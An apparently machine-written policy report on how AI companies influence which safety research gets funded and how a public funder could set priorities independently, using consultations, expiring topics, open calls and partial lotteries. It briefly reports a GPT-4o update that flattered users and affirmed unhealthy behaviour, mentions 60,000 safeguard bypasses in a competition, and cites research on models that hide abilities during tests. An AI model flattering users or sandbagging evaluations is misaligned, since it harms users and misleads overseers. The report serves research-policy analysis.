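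Companies can also miss failures in their own products. OpenAI's tests reportedly did not catch that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model had made it so flattering that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour. Outsiders with ordinary access have found many problems. Participants in one large competition found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Researchers who analysed public Reddit posts found a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence on ChatGPT nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. Psychologists and doctors might have ranked that problem higher than engineers did, and a funder could have heard about it from them without any company's help.

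## What studies show about industry influence on AI research

Companies can influence research without attending any consultation, because they employ many of the researchers and own the systems others want to study. People have tried to measure this influence by interviewing policy experts, coding news reports, counting papers and asking specialists to rank research topics. Most of this work covers what companies publish or what people believe about them, and very little tracks public money.

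### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a grant-making foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, people named agenda-setting, in which companies emphasize some problems and downplay others until officials adopt their view. People brought up direct advocacy in 13 interviews and academic capture, in which companies influence academics who then influence officials, in 10. They brought up the selective release of information in 9.

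Some interviewees described how industry influence works. Companies hold workshops for policymakers and use them to frame which harms matter most. They also like to argue over technical details, which one interviewee compared to debating the military on its own statistics. University researchers who need a company's computers may end up doing work useful to the company. Another interviewee pointed out that a company doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because it can support academics who already agree with it.

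Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms and asked which ones mattered, which may have raised the number who cited each one. Even so, none said that companies threatened officials, and only one mentioned companies overloading them with information.

The 15 out of 17 figure shows how common a belief was in this small group, not how often agenda-setting succeeded. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which decisions counted as capture. The interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. They were about regulation, and research funding came up mainly as an indirect way to influence regulators.

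### Capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and media reports, then marked 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They used 25 of the articles to test the list. The main counts come from the other 75, all from the news agency Reuters. The most common kinds of mechanism were attempts to shape public discussion and "elusion of law", their term for violations or contentious readings of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law.

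These counts partly reflect what a news agency covers, which includes lawsuits and public statements but usually not quiet conversations between a company and a grants officer. The total can't be used to calculate a rate of capture, because the articles are not a sample of public decisions. Some instances may not be capture, since a company can break copyright law without changing a government decision. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure the extent of capture, although they want the public to treat it as an emergency.

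The paper's review of earlier work is more relevant to research. It describes companies paying for doctorates, employing professors part-time and sponsoring conferences, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where the paper itself appeared in 2026. Sponsorship evidently does not stop a conference from publishing harsh criticism of the industry, though it could have subtler effects.

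### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) measures what companies do by counting their papers. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Using keywords and then an AI model that read titles and abstracts, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

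The companies increasingly focused their safety work on alignment and testing, mostly before a model's release, and gave bias less attention. Safety overall still made up a larger share of their papers (16 per cent) than of the universities' (12 per cent).

Strauss and colleagues put most emphasis on topics that matter once people are using a product, such as medical use and misinformation. They found these topics made up only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The table restates their counts per 1,000 papers on generative AI, adjusted for each institution's share of the authors.

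| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits, disclosure and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

The table shows almost no gap in audits or manipulative behaviour, where the gaps should be widest if companies were avoiding research that could embarrass them. The numbers are small, though (six company papers on behaviour, for example). None of the papers on behaviour, from companies or universities, covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

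The gap in medicine may simply reflect how Strauss and colleagues found the papers. They searched for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", and only 26 per cent of the matches were about safety. A paper presenting a new tool for doctors would match, and universities with medical schools write many of those. In finance, 18 per cent of the matches were about safety.

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to errors, which fits Stigler's idea that an industry favours whatever makes its product more valuable. But errors are the fault users encounter most often, so a company acting in the public interest would also study them.

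Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, and outsiders cannot count unpublished work. A company might monitor its products closely after release without publishing anything about it. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what companies would do without public money, though a better guide to what outsiders can learn from the companies.

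Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial incentives and on a philosophy concerned with human extinction, but they did not test either explanation. Three foundations funded their work, which is part of the AI Disclosures Project. The project recommends that companies give researchers access to their usage data.

### The same emphasis across the field

The topics that companies study look less suspicious when the wider field studies them too. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used AI models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on safety. About 72 per cent of these dealt with interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Fewer than 1 per cent used evidence from deployed systems, compared with about 5 per cent of papers on AI ethics.

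Silva did not separate company authors from university authors, so the count cannot show whether companies or universities led. Part of the result also comes from how Silva defined safety. Silva deliberately used a narrow definition, drawn from the companies' safety frameworks and the field's research agendas, and classed most work on harm to particular groups as ethics.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for discussion of two risks that they believe the field overlooks: addiction to AI systems and deskilling, the loss of abilities through relying on AI. They searched the technical documents for seven families of models from American and Chinese companies, and papers from leading conferences. They found little about either risk in the documents or the papers. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with mental health or human thinking.

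Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations, including academic capture. The others are that regulation pushes companies towards certain risks, that companies want users to trust their products, that some harms are easier to identify, and that researchers prefer problems where they can publish quickly. They admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception.

One of Silva's findings is evidence against the idea that universities simply copy companies. The companies' safety frameworks focus on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3 per cent) were about tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, scheming by models or ways to control them. If academics had taken their topics from those frameworks, we would expect many more such papers.

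Academics may instead study what they can access. A university researcher can download an open model and attack it, but cannot see how millions of people use ChatGPT. Companies could therefore push outside research towards models and away from users just by keeping their usage data private. Cost also favours studying models. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands.

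### Academics' ties to companies

Funders often turn to universities for independent advice, but many academics have worked with companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing. About 28 per cent had at least one author affiliated with a company, rising to more than a third in 2024. Fewer than 3 per cent came from company authors alone. Bosten and Kleinberg call every such affiliation a conflict of interest, but they do not claim that these affiliations changed anyone's findings. The organisation that runs the field's main conferences does not require authors to declare conflicts.

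By contrast, *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), a newer and broader study, found that among computer science papers citing large AI models, the share with a company author fell from 19.2 per cent in 2018–2022 to 9.1 per cent in 2023–2025. The study covered 104,226 papers that cite these models, in computer science and other fields. Different samples probably explain the disagreement, since company authors are most common at the top language conferences, while the broader study includes many academics who had only recently started to use AI. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) also reports that academic and company researchers write papers together less often than chance would predict.

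Public and non-profit funders support more AI papers than companies do. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that 10 per cent of papers at ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding, while about 51 per cent had public or non-profit funding.

Computing credits, which Amazon gives to Britain's Alignment Project, might influence research in a different way. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging credits from companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use openly downloadable models. They suggest that credits work only on the supplier's platform, while donated hardware can run anything. But the gap halved when they allowed for the size of the models. Among papers whose authors' countries they knew, it shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Funding source explained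 less than 1 per cent of the variation in how papers used AI, so any effect is small at most.

All these counts rely on what authors report in their papers, which can miss many ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals against public records of the authors' recent jobs, funding and joint work with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties covered by the journals' disclosure rules in 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent of the papers disclosed any. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because when the researchers compared public records with the CVs of academics who edited these papers, the records included only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

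Papers with industry ties were also unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves behave. This is the clearest sign of a skew towards blaming users instead of the product. However, the companies may have sought out academics who already studied users, in which case the money had less effect on what researchers believed than on which of them prospered. The finding also doesn't show that AI safety research has the same skew.

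Academics with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have ties, and those with six or more almost always did. A funder that invites the most prominent academics to balance the companies could therefore end up with a panel on which most members have worked with those companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call these ties disclosable, not corrupt, and an academic who has worked inside a company may know things that others do not. But officials can only allow for ties they know about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent 2024 paper on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom, including Meta's vice president for AI research, had company affiliations that the paper did not disclose.

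### What experts rank highly

If companies favour the wrong topics, independent experts should prefer different ones. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI safety and security from 1 to 5 on two questions. These were whether solving an area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. They multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

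Research on predicting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second, followed by tests for deception and related behaviour, oversight of AI agents, and tests for cyberattack skills.

Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part. They came from universities, companies and civil society, and rated only areas they knew, so each of the top five scores is based on three to nine ratings. The weapons tests ranked second with a score of 20.22, based on ratings from three people. If one of those people had rated the tests' importance one point lower, the tests would have scored 18.78 and dropped to fifth place or lower.

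The researchers mainly invited people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, so many participants were judging their own specialities. All but one participant rated at least one area highly on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but few people spend their careers on a subject they think is unimportant or hopeless. The survey also deliberately left out policy and social research, as the Singapore Consensus did.

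The experts largely agreed with the companies, whose own safety frameworks already call for tests for weapons knowledge, cyberattack skills and loss of control. This agreement supports the simplest explanation for company research, that companies study some topics because they matter. But some of the experts worked in industry, and others may have learned what to worry about from it, which weakens that support.

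The survey's score also doesn't account for whether companies would have paid for the work anyway, so a topic could rank first even if they would have. O'Brien and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recommending independent tests, which a company cannot provide by testing its own model for dangerous abilities.

The experts also ranked research on interactions between AI systems highly. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none specifically about making such interactions safe. A topic that experts value and companies have neglected is a good candidate for public money, though this count is more than two years old and companies have since deployed many more AI agents.

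*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems as most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Several other items in their top ten would protect the models themselves. Companies would gain from public help in guarding their most valuable property, but everyone else would gain too if a stolen model could be used in attacks.

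Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses which recommendations could expand these firms' markets. These recommendations include five of the ten most important priorities, such as auditing protocols and permission systems for agents. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

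This does not mean the firms skewed the list. The participants did the ranking, and people who start security companies presumably choose problems they think are important. RAND, the research organisation that employs four of the authors, gave the disclosure to reviewers with no financial stake and asked them to check whether the method favoured the firms, which is much more than most consultations do. But reviewers checking a method for flaws cannot tell what a workshop without those firms would have chosen.

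### Does public funding follow?

Company research generally differs in emphasis from university research, but less than critics suggest. Much of the emphasis on models is common to the whole field, and there is a good reason for it: finding a fault before release is better than finding it afterwards.

None of these studies shows whether public funders have adopted the companies' emphasis. *Studying People to Study AI* comes closest, reporting that past grants mainly went to technical work on alignment and giving OpenAI's own grants and Britain's Alignment Project as examples. A resemblance between two programmes is weak evidence of influence, especially when the British one set out to fund alignment and its staff looked for neglected questions within that field.

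Researchers could test this with existing methods. Gnewuch and Ruas identified who funded each paper, and Silva sorted safety papers by topic. Combining these methods would show which topics each public funder supported each year and whether those topics shifted after the companies' did. Even then, a shared shift could have a cause other than industry influence, such as a discovery that made a topic more promising.

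Topics that companies abandon would make a better test, because a company may drop a problem for commercial reasons even though it remains just as serious for the public. Bias is a possible example. Strauss and colleagues report that companies lost interest in it, but Silva found that ethics research, much of it about fairness, stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of all conference papers from 2020 to 2025, although its share fell to 4.2 per cent at the technical conferences. Nobody has checked whether public grants for that work fell.

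## How a funder can use a consultation that incumbents dominate

Most of the evidence on how governments set research priorities with interested parties comes from European regions that were trying to grow their economies. A funder of AI safety research has a different purpose, so only some of that evidence applies.

### How far the regional evidence carries over

Laranja and colleagues point out that innovation policy long assumed every new technology was beneficial, so governments had no need to prefer one direction of innovation to another. Safety research exists because that assumption can be wrong. Foray (2018), in *Smart specialisation strategies and industrial modernisation*, uses the term *directionality failure* for cases where innovation does not happen where society needs it. Too little research on how AI models deceive people would be an example. Regions have begun to adopt social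 aims. Prognos and CSIL classified 1,064 priorities from the 2021–2027 smart specialisation strategies and found that 26 per cent concerned social challenges such as health and security. But the outcome studies cover the economic results of earlier strategies, so we cannot tell from them how well social priorities work.

*Smart specialisation programmes and implementation* (Foray and Rainoldi, 2013) gives regions eight criteria for choosing priorities, and only two suit AI safety without changes. Those two require a project to open up a field that others can build on and to need public money. A third, that many partners take part, is sometimes relevant. The other five concern closeness to the market, importance to the regional economy, leadership in a niche, links with local industries and the region's ability to keep the benefits. Keeping the benefits local would be perverse in safety research,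 because a method that makes models safer does the most good if every company copies it.

Success is also harder to measure in safety research. A region that backs the wrong industry can see disappointing jobs and output figures within a few years, even if economists disagree about the cause, but nobody can count the accidents that safety research prevented. A safety funder therefore gets less warning that it has chosen badly, and has more reason to take care over how it chooses.

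Regions had good reason to build on their strengths, because a new industry can hire workers and use suppliers that are already there. Safety research has a little of this advantage, since a team that can attack chatbots can soon learn to attack AI agents. But the worst dangers may be far from anything researchers are now good at. Foray and Goenaga (2013), in *The goals of Smart Specialisation*, argued that even a region should ask what it would benefit from specialising in, and not only where it is strong. Foray also described a pattern called radical foundation, in which a new field has no direct link with existing ones. He considered it less common than the other patterns, but a safety funder may need it more often than regions do.

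AI also changes much faster than a regional economy. Foray and Rainoldi's timetable allowed 18 months to choose the first priorities and 24 months for the rest, with an evaluation after about three years and a fresh start after four. By contrast, the Singapore Consensus dropped several topics in little more than a year, and DARPA promised to revisit its list every six months. On the regional timetable, an evaluation would often cover models that nobody used any more. Fast change makes recent information from companies more valuable and a slow consultation less useful.

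The regional findings that best apply to AI safety are those about how people behave in consultations. Whether the subject is ceramics or AI, organisations with staff to spare turn up, people who hope for grants have a reason to keep coming, and officials avoid arguments by writing broad lists. The findings about growth and jobs hardly apply. The regional findings are therefore a better guide to how a consultation can go wrong than to how much harm a bad one does.

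### Take facts from companies and rank topics elsewhere

Foray admits that there is "no magic solution" to capture by the regular participants, but proposes ways to limit it, including narrow priorities, an open process, continuous monitoring and the power to drop whatever isn't working. Someone has to be responsible for these measures. According to Fonseca and Maguire, the EU's guidelines for 2021–2027 require a designated body to manage each strategy and make sure that a wide range of people can take part. The EU also ties funding to its conditions. If a region has not met the conditions for an objective, it may enter spending under that objective in its accounts only if the spending helps to meet them (European Union, 2023).

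The designated body in an AI safety programme should start by asking companies for facts: what their newest models do, which safety methods have failed and what they have stopped working on. It should talk to each company separately, because a joint meeting tends to hide disagreements. Companies want different things, as one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues stressed. The funder also needs technical staff who can check the answers. Wei and colleagues recommend building such expertise in both government and civil society.

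A separate panel with no company employees should then rank the topics. The evidence for this step is mostly theoretical, with some support from medical research. Drug companies with half the votes on a European board turned down work on epidemics. The James Lind Alliance has shown that patients and clinicians can agree on a ranking without companies.

A funder cannot prevent capture just by having different offices rank the priorities and make the payments. Fonseca and Maguire report that in the Netherlands, separate authorities manage the EU money and take responsibility for the strategies. But in the north, the board responsible for the strategy includes entrepreneurs and research institutions, so interested parties still help choose the priorities.

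A panel without companies could hand the agenda to academics or philanthropists instead. Universities dominated the process in many European regions, and a foundation that pays for much of a field's training influences who counts as an expert long before any panel meets. The funder should therefore apply the same rules to everyone. Nobody who ranks the topics should apply for money in that round, and no single employer or donor should have ties to more than a small share of the panel. These rules will exclude some of the best-informed people, but they can still give evidence, as the companies do.

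The panel should also rank narrow topics. Foray's example is flexible manufacturing for shoes, rather than the whole footwear industry. In a field as broad as "energy", he argues, a dozen projects have too little in common to help one another. For an AI safety funder, "interpretability" is too broad, but "ways to detect a model that hides an ability during tests" is narrow enough. Someone might write a narrow topic around one company's product, but the panel can reduce this risk by describing the problem and letting applicants choose the method.

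### Ask what companies would do anyway

Foray and Rainoldi told regions to reject projects so profitable that firms would do them without support. The additionality calculation leads to the same conclusion about research that companies would do anyway. But a company that wants a subsidy has reason to understate what it would do without one.

Officials can at least ask for existing evidence. A company can show how many people work on a topic and how much computing it has set aside for them, and former employees may know whether a project is likely to continue. Abandoned projects are especially worth asking about, because the company has shown that it won't pay for them.

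A funder could also offer to leave a topic off its list if a company publicly promised to do the research and release the results by a certain date. If the company accepted, the public would get the research without paying for it. If it refused, it might not have planned to do the work or might not want to publish it, and either would be a reason for public funding. But a company might also refuse because it hoped for a subsidy, so a refusal would suggest a need for public funding without proving it.

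The regions' rule of outright rejection is too strict for AI safety. Companies do work that outsiders never see, and the public may need an independent version of a test even when every developer runs its own. The funder should use the answers to adjust the ranking, but not to remove topics automatically. The main drawbacks of this step are the staff time it takes and the occasional mistake when a company promises research and then cancels it.

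### Publish who asked for what

The funder should publish every nomination, along with the nominator's name and financial interests and the panel's reasons for accepting or refusing it. Board minutes showed who had turned down the epidemics proposal, but Europe's regional strategies contain no such record.

Wei and colleagues recommend stronger rules on transparency and ethics for AI policy in general. The funder would also have to check what people declare, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that many academics in social media research did not disclose their ties to companies. Checking the public records of 30 panel members might take an official a few weeks.

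Foray argues that companies given public support to explore a new field should have to accept audits and rules on sharing what they learn, because companies that explore on their own tend to keep the results to themselves. An AI safety funder could apply this to any company that wants a say in the programme, for instance by asking for a summary of failed methods that the funder may publish after six months.

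Publicity will make companies more guarded. A developer may describe a weakness in its model in private but not in a document that attackers and customers can read. The funder could let companies give facts in confidence, publishing only the date and subject of each briefing, but require any request to fund a topic or move it up the list to be public. Some information would still be lost because companies might fear leaks.

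### Bring in the people who are missing

An open invitation mostly attracts people who already follow the subject. For an AI safety programme, the people most likely to be missing include teachers, hospital security staff, doctors who treat people harmed by chatbots, and small firms that rely on AI systems they cannot inspect.

Some regions have actively sought participants. Fonseca and Maguire report that officials in Warmińsko-Mazurskie, in north-eastern Poland, appointed people to encourage local organisations to cooperate and help them propose ideas. Pomorskie made a particular effort to reach places outside its main cities. In the northern Netherlands, social organisations gained a bigger role in the 2021–2027 strategy. The new rules changed less elsewhere, and the Basque Country still involved few civil society groups.

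A funder can also name the missing groups in its rules. For example, the EU regulation requires governments to cooperate with civil society organisations, among others, on strategies for gender equality and poverty.

Paying people to attend would probably help most, because a hospital or small charity cannot easily spare anyone for a week. Paying 40 people £500 a day for five days would cost £100,000, or 0.1 per cent of a £100 million programme. Many of these participants will not know the technical literature, so it makes sense to ask them about problems and leave the methods to researchers. The James Lind Alliance has found questions that specialists had missed, which is encouraging, but there is no good estimate of how often new participants improve a list of priorities.

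All this takes time, which matters when AI is changing quickly. If safety findings lose half their value with each year of delay, three extra months of consultation would reduce the programme's value by about 16 per cent. The consultation would have to improve the choice of research by about 19 per cent to make up for that. An improvement of that size is plausible for a funder's first list, when nobody has heard from these groups, but less plausible for a revision six months later. A funder could hold a wide consultation every two years and let a small panel make urgent changes in between.

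### Keep some money off the list

Even a careful consultation will miss things, so the funder should reserve part of its budget for proposals on topics that are not on the list. Foray and Rainoldi recommended a similar rule for an imaginary region, reserving 40 per cent of the money for a large but sluggish food industry, 40 per cent for a lively high-tech cluster and 20 per cent for a group of small suppliers to carmakers. They argued that without such a rule the high-tech cluster would win all the money because it could write so many good proposals. They used the example to explain their reasoning and did not test it.

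Reserving money for an open call protects a funder against a skewed list of topics, but reduces the benefit if the list is good. Suppose that each pound produces £1 of benefit if spent on a good list, 50p if spent on a skewed list, and 80p if spent through an open call, whatever the state of the list. A £100 million programme that funds only the list then produces £100 million of benefit if the list is good and £50 million if it is skewed. If the funder moves £25 million to an open call, those totals become £95 million and £57.5 million. The open call therefore loses £5 million of benefit when the list is good and gains £7.5 million when it is skewed, so it increases the expected benefit only if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the list is skewed. Different assumptions would change that threshold.

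Evidence from Britain also counts against relying on open calls. The medical funders that mostly waited for researchers' ideas supported a narrower range of trials than the health departments that set their own questions. Researchers who choose their own topics may propose whatever their field already does. The funder should therefore accept proposals in this part of the programme only if they address a problem that is not on the list, and include reviewers from outside AI.

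Many outsiders have no access to the most capable models, so even an excellent proposal may be impossible to carry out. The funder should negotiate access with AI companies for all its grant holders before the call for proposals opens, and the companies should have no say over individual projects. Where a company refuses, researchers can often use openly downloadable models instead, although these lag behind the best closed ones. But research on how a company uses its newest models internally requires either the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. The funder should publish any refusal.

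### Score independently and draw lots near the cut-off

Companies that contribute money or computing power to a programme should not score its applications. The Alignment Project lets donors score applications, which gives them a chance to favour proposals that suit them. Independent reviewers are the obvious alternative, although some donors might give less if they had no say.

Independent reviewers still make errors. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, repeatedly resampled the scores that panel members had given to about 2,700 proposals at Australia's main medical research funder. About 9 per cent of the proposals were funded every time and 61 per cent were never funded. The other 29 per cent were funded or rejected depending on which scores were drawn. A slight bias in one reviewer can decide whether proposals like these are funded.

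Some funders now use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers assess the proposals and the funder chooses between some of them at random. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists New Zealand's Health Research Council, the Swiss National Science Foundation, the European Research Council and the British Academy among these funders. Several wanted to save the time reviewers spend arguing over close cases. Supporters of lotteries also hope to encourage riskier research and reduce the effect of reviewers' bias.

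A lottery limits what a biased reviewer can achieve. Suppose a reviewer adds just enough to a favourite proposal's score to move it past the cutoff. In an ordinary competition, this raises its chance of funding from zero to 100 per cent. If passing the cutoff only enters the proposal in a draw with even odds, its chance rises to 50 per cent. But a lottery doesn't correct bias in the list of topics, and it doesn't stop a reviewer from scoring a favourite so high that it is funded without entering the draw.

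According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most funders that use lotteries set a minimum score and draw the winners from all the proposals above it. An outstanding proposal can then lose to one that is clearly worse. Funders would do better to fund the best proposals outright and draw lots only among those close to the cut-off.

A sharp boundary around the draw can also make a proposal's odds change abruptly when another proposal's score changes. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* gives an example with two awards. The best proposal gets one, and the next two each have a 1 in 2 chance of the other. If a fourth proposal's score then rises enough for it to enter the draw, all three in the draw have a 1 in 3 chance, although the original two haven't changed. The funder can reduce this effect by making a proposal's odds rise gradually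 with its score, but that is harder to explain to applicants.

Lotteries should, in theory, also save applicants' time, but the saving may be small in practice. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) calculates that if 45 per cent of proposals qualify for a draw, the competition is as efficient as one that funds 45 per cent of proposals, however few win the draw. This is because applicants gain less from polishing a proposal that is already good enough to qualify. But when Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme for *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), most said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. Of the 126 who replied, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for that scheme, which funds unusually exploratory research, but only 40 per cent favoured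 one for other grants.

The British Academy reported more diverse winners and institutions after the first year of its trial, in an announcement cited by *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024). That result is useful for a funder worried about incumbents, but it doesn't show whether the research was better.

Another way to protect unusual ideas is a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) favours funding the proposals that just missed the cut instead. The risk of capture is another reason to avoid golden tickets, because a reviewer with an undisclosed interest could use one to award a whole grant.

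### Let priorities expire

Each priority should end on a fixed date unless the panel renews it. Otherwise a topic can survive because nobody wants to argue for removing it. Foray and Rainoldi expected priorities to lose their special funding after four or five years, though an activity that had taken shape by then could still get money from ordinary measures such as research tax credits.

Foray (2018) treats every priority as a gamble, which makes sense only if the funder learns the result. Prognos and CSIL found that the systems for monitoring smart specialisation remain fragmented, so many regions are poorly placed to do this. An expiry date for each priority helps even when monitoring is weak, because people who want to keep a topic must then show that it is still worthwhile. Grant holders on the topic should give evidence at the review but not vote.

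Four or five years is too long for AI safety, but DARPA's six months would be too short for a doctoral student. The funder can solve this by giving priorities and grants different lengths. A priority might expire after two years, ending new awards, while existing grants continue for their full three or four years. Foray also cites work by Rammer and Klingebiel that supports funding projects in stages, so that a funder can stop failing projects early and give more to those that are going well. That saves money, but each extra decision takes time and gives a reviewer with a stake in the result another chance to influence it.

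Expiry dates harm slow research. Some problems may need ten years of work, and good scientists will avoid a field if they expect its funding to end. The panel can renew a topic as often as it likes, but it should have to give its reasons each time.

### An example with £100 million

Suppose a government has £100 million for AI safety research and gives each project £0.5 million, slightly more than the Alignment Project's average. Ignoring running costs, it can fund 200 projects. The split below is only an illustration, and no study shows that it is better than other splits.

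| Part of the programme | Budget | Projects | How the funder chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed topics | £60 million | 120 | Highest scores |
| Open call | £25 million | 50 | Highest scores among proposals on other topics |
| Randomised band | £15 million | 30 | Draw among the 60 proposals that came closest to winning |

The 60 proposals in the draw are the next 40 on listed topics and the next 20 from the open call. The funder draws half of each group, which brings the total to 140 projects on listed topics and 60 on others. Companies supply facts used throughout the programme and, like everyone else, can nominate topics for the list, but they don't vote on the ranking or take part in the scoring.

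The draw also gives the funder a fair comparison group, which regional policy never had. The 30 winners and 30 losers differ only by chance, so the funder can check a few years later how many of the losing teams did the research anyway. If nearly all of them did, the programme was paying for research that would have happened without it. The comparison covers only proposals near the cut-off, and the losers have to agree to answer questions, but it would be better evidence on additionality than anything a company could say about its own plans.

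### How much one programme can learn

The funder would also like to know whether the listed topics produced better research than the open call. A success rate of 50 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other would be a big difference, but chance can easily hide a real difference of that size or produce one when the groups are equally good.

Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80 per cent *power*. For two groups of equal size, the number of projects needed in each is approximately

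*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two success rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen levels of risk and power. Rates of 0.5 and 0.3 give 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 90 projects in each group. At £0.5 million each, the 180 projects would cost £90 million.

Most programmes are smaller than that. If the Alignment Project had split its 60 grants equally between two ways of choosing topics, it would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The £100 million programme, with 140 projects in one group and 60 in the other, would have just under an 80 per cent chance. Even then, the open call might have attracted different researchers, so a clear result would not prove that the choice of topics caused the difference.

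Fewer projects are needed to answer the draw's simpler question. If 95 per cent of the winners completed their research and only 40 per cent of the losers did, fewer than ten projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If 70 per cent of the losers completed theirs, it would take about 32 in each group, slightly more than the example has.

All this assumes that people can recognise a successful project, which is difficult in safety research. A study that proves a popular method useless may be worth more than one that slightly improves it. Before starting, each team should write down the question it will answer and what results would settle it. Reviewers who don't know whether the topic was on the list can then judge whether the project answered its question, whatever the result.

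Those reviewers will make mistakes too. If they misjudge one project in five, whether it succeeded or failed, true success rates of 50 and 30 per cent will appear to be 50 and 38 per cent. The funder would then need about 264 projects in each group instead of 90, at a total cost of £264 million. A single safety programme is unlikely to be that large, so funders in several countries would have to pool their results, which would require them to agree on a definition of success before making the grants.
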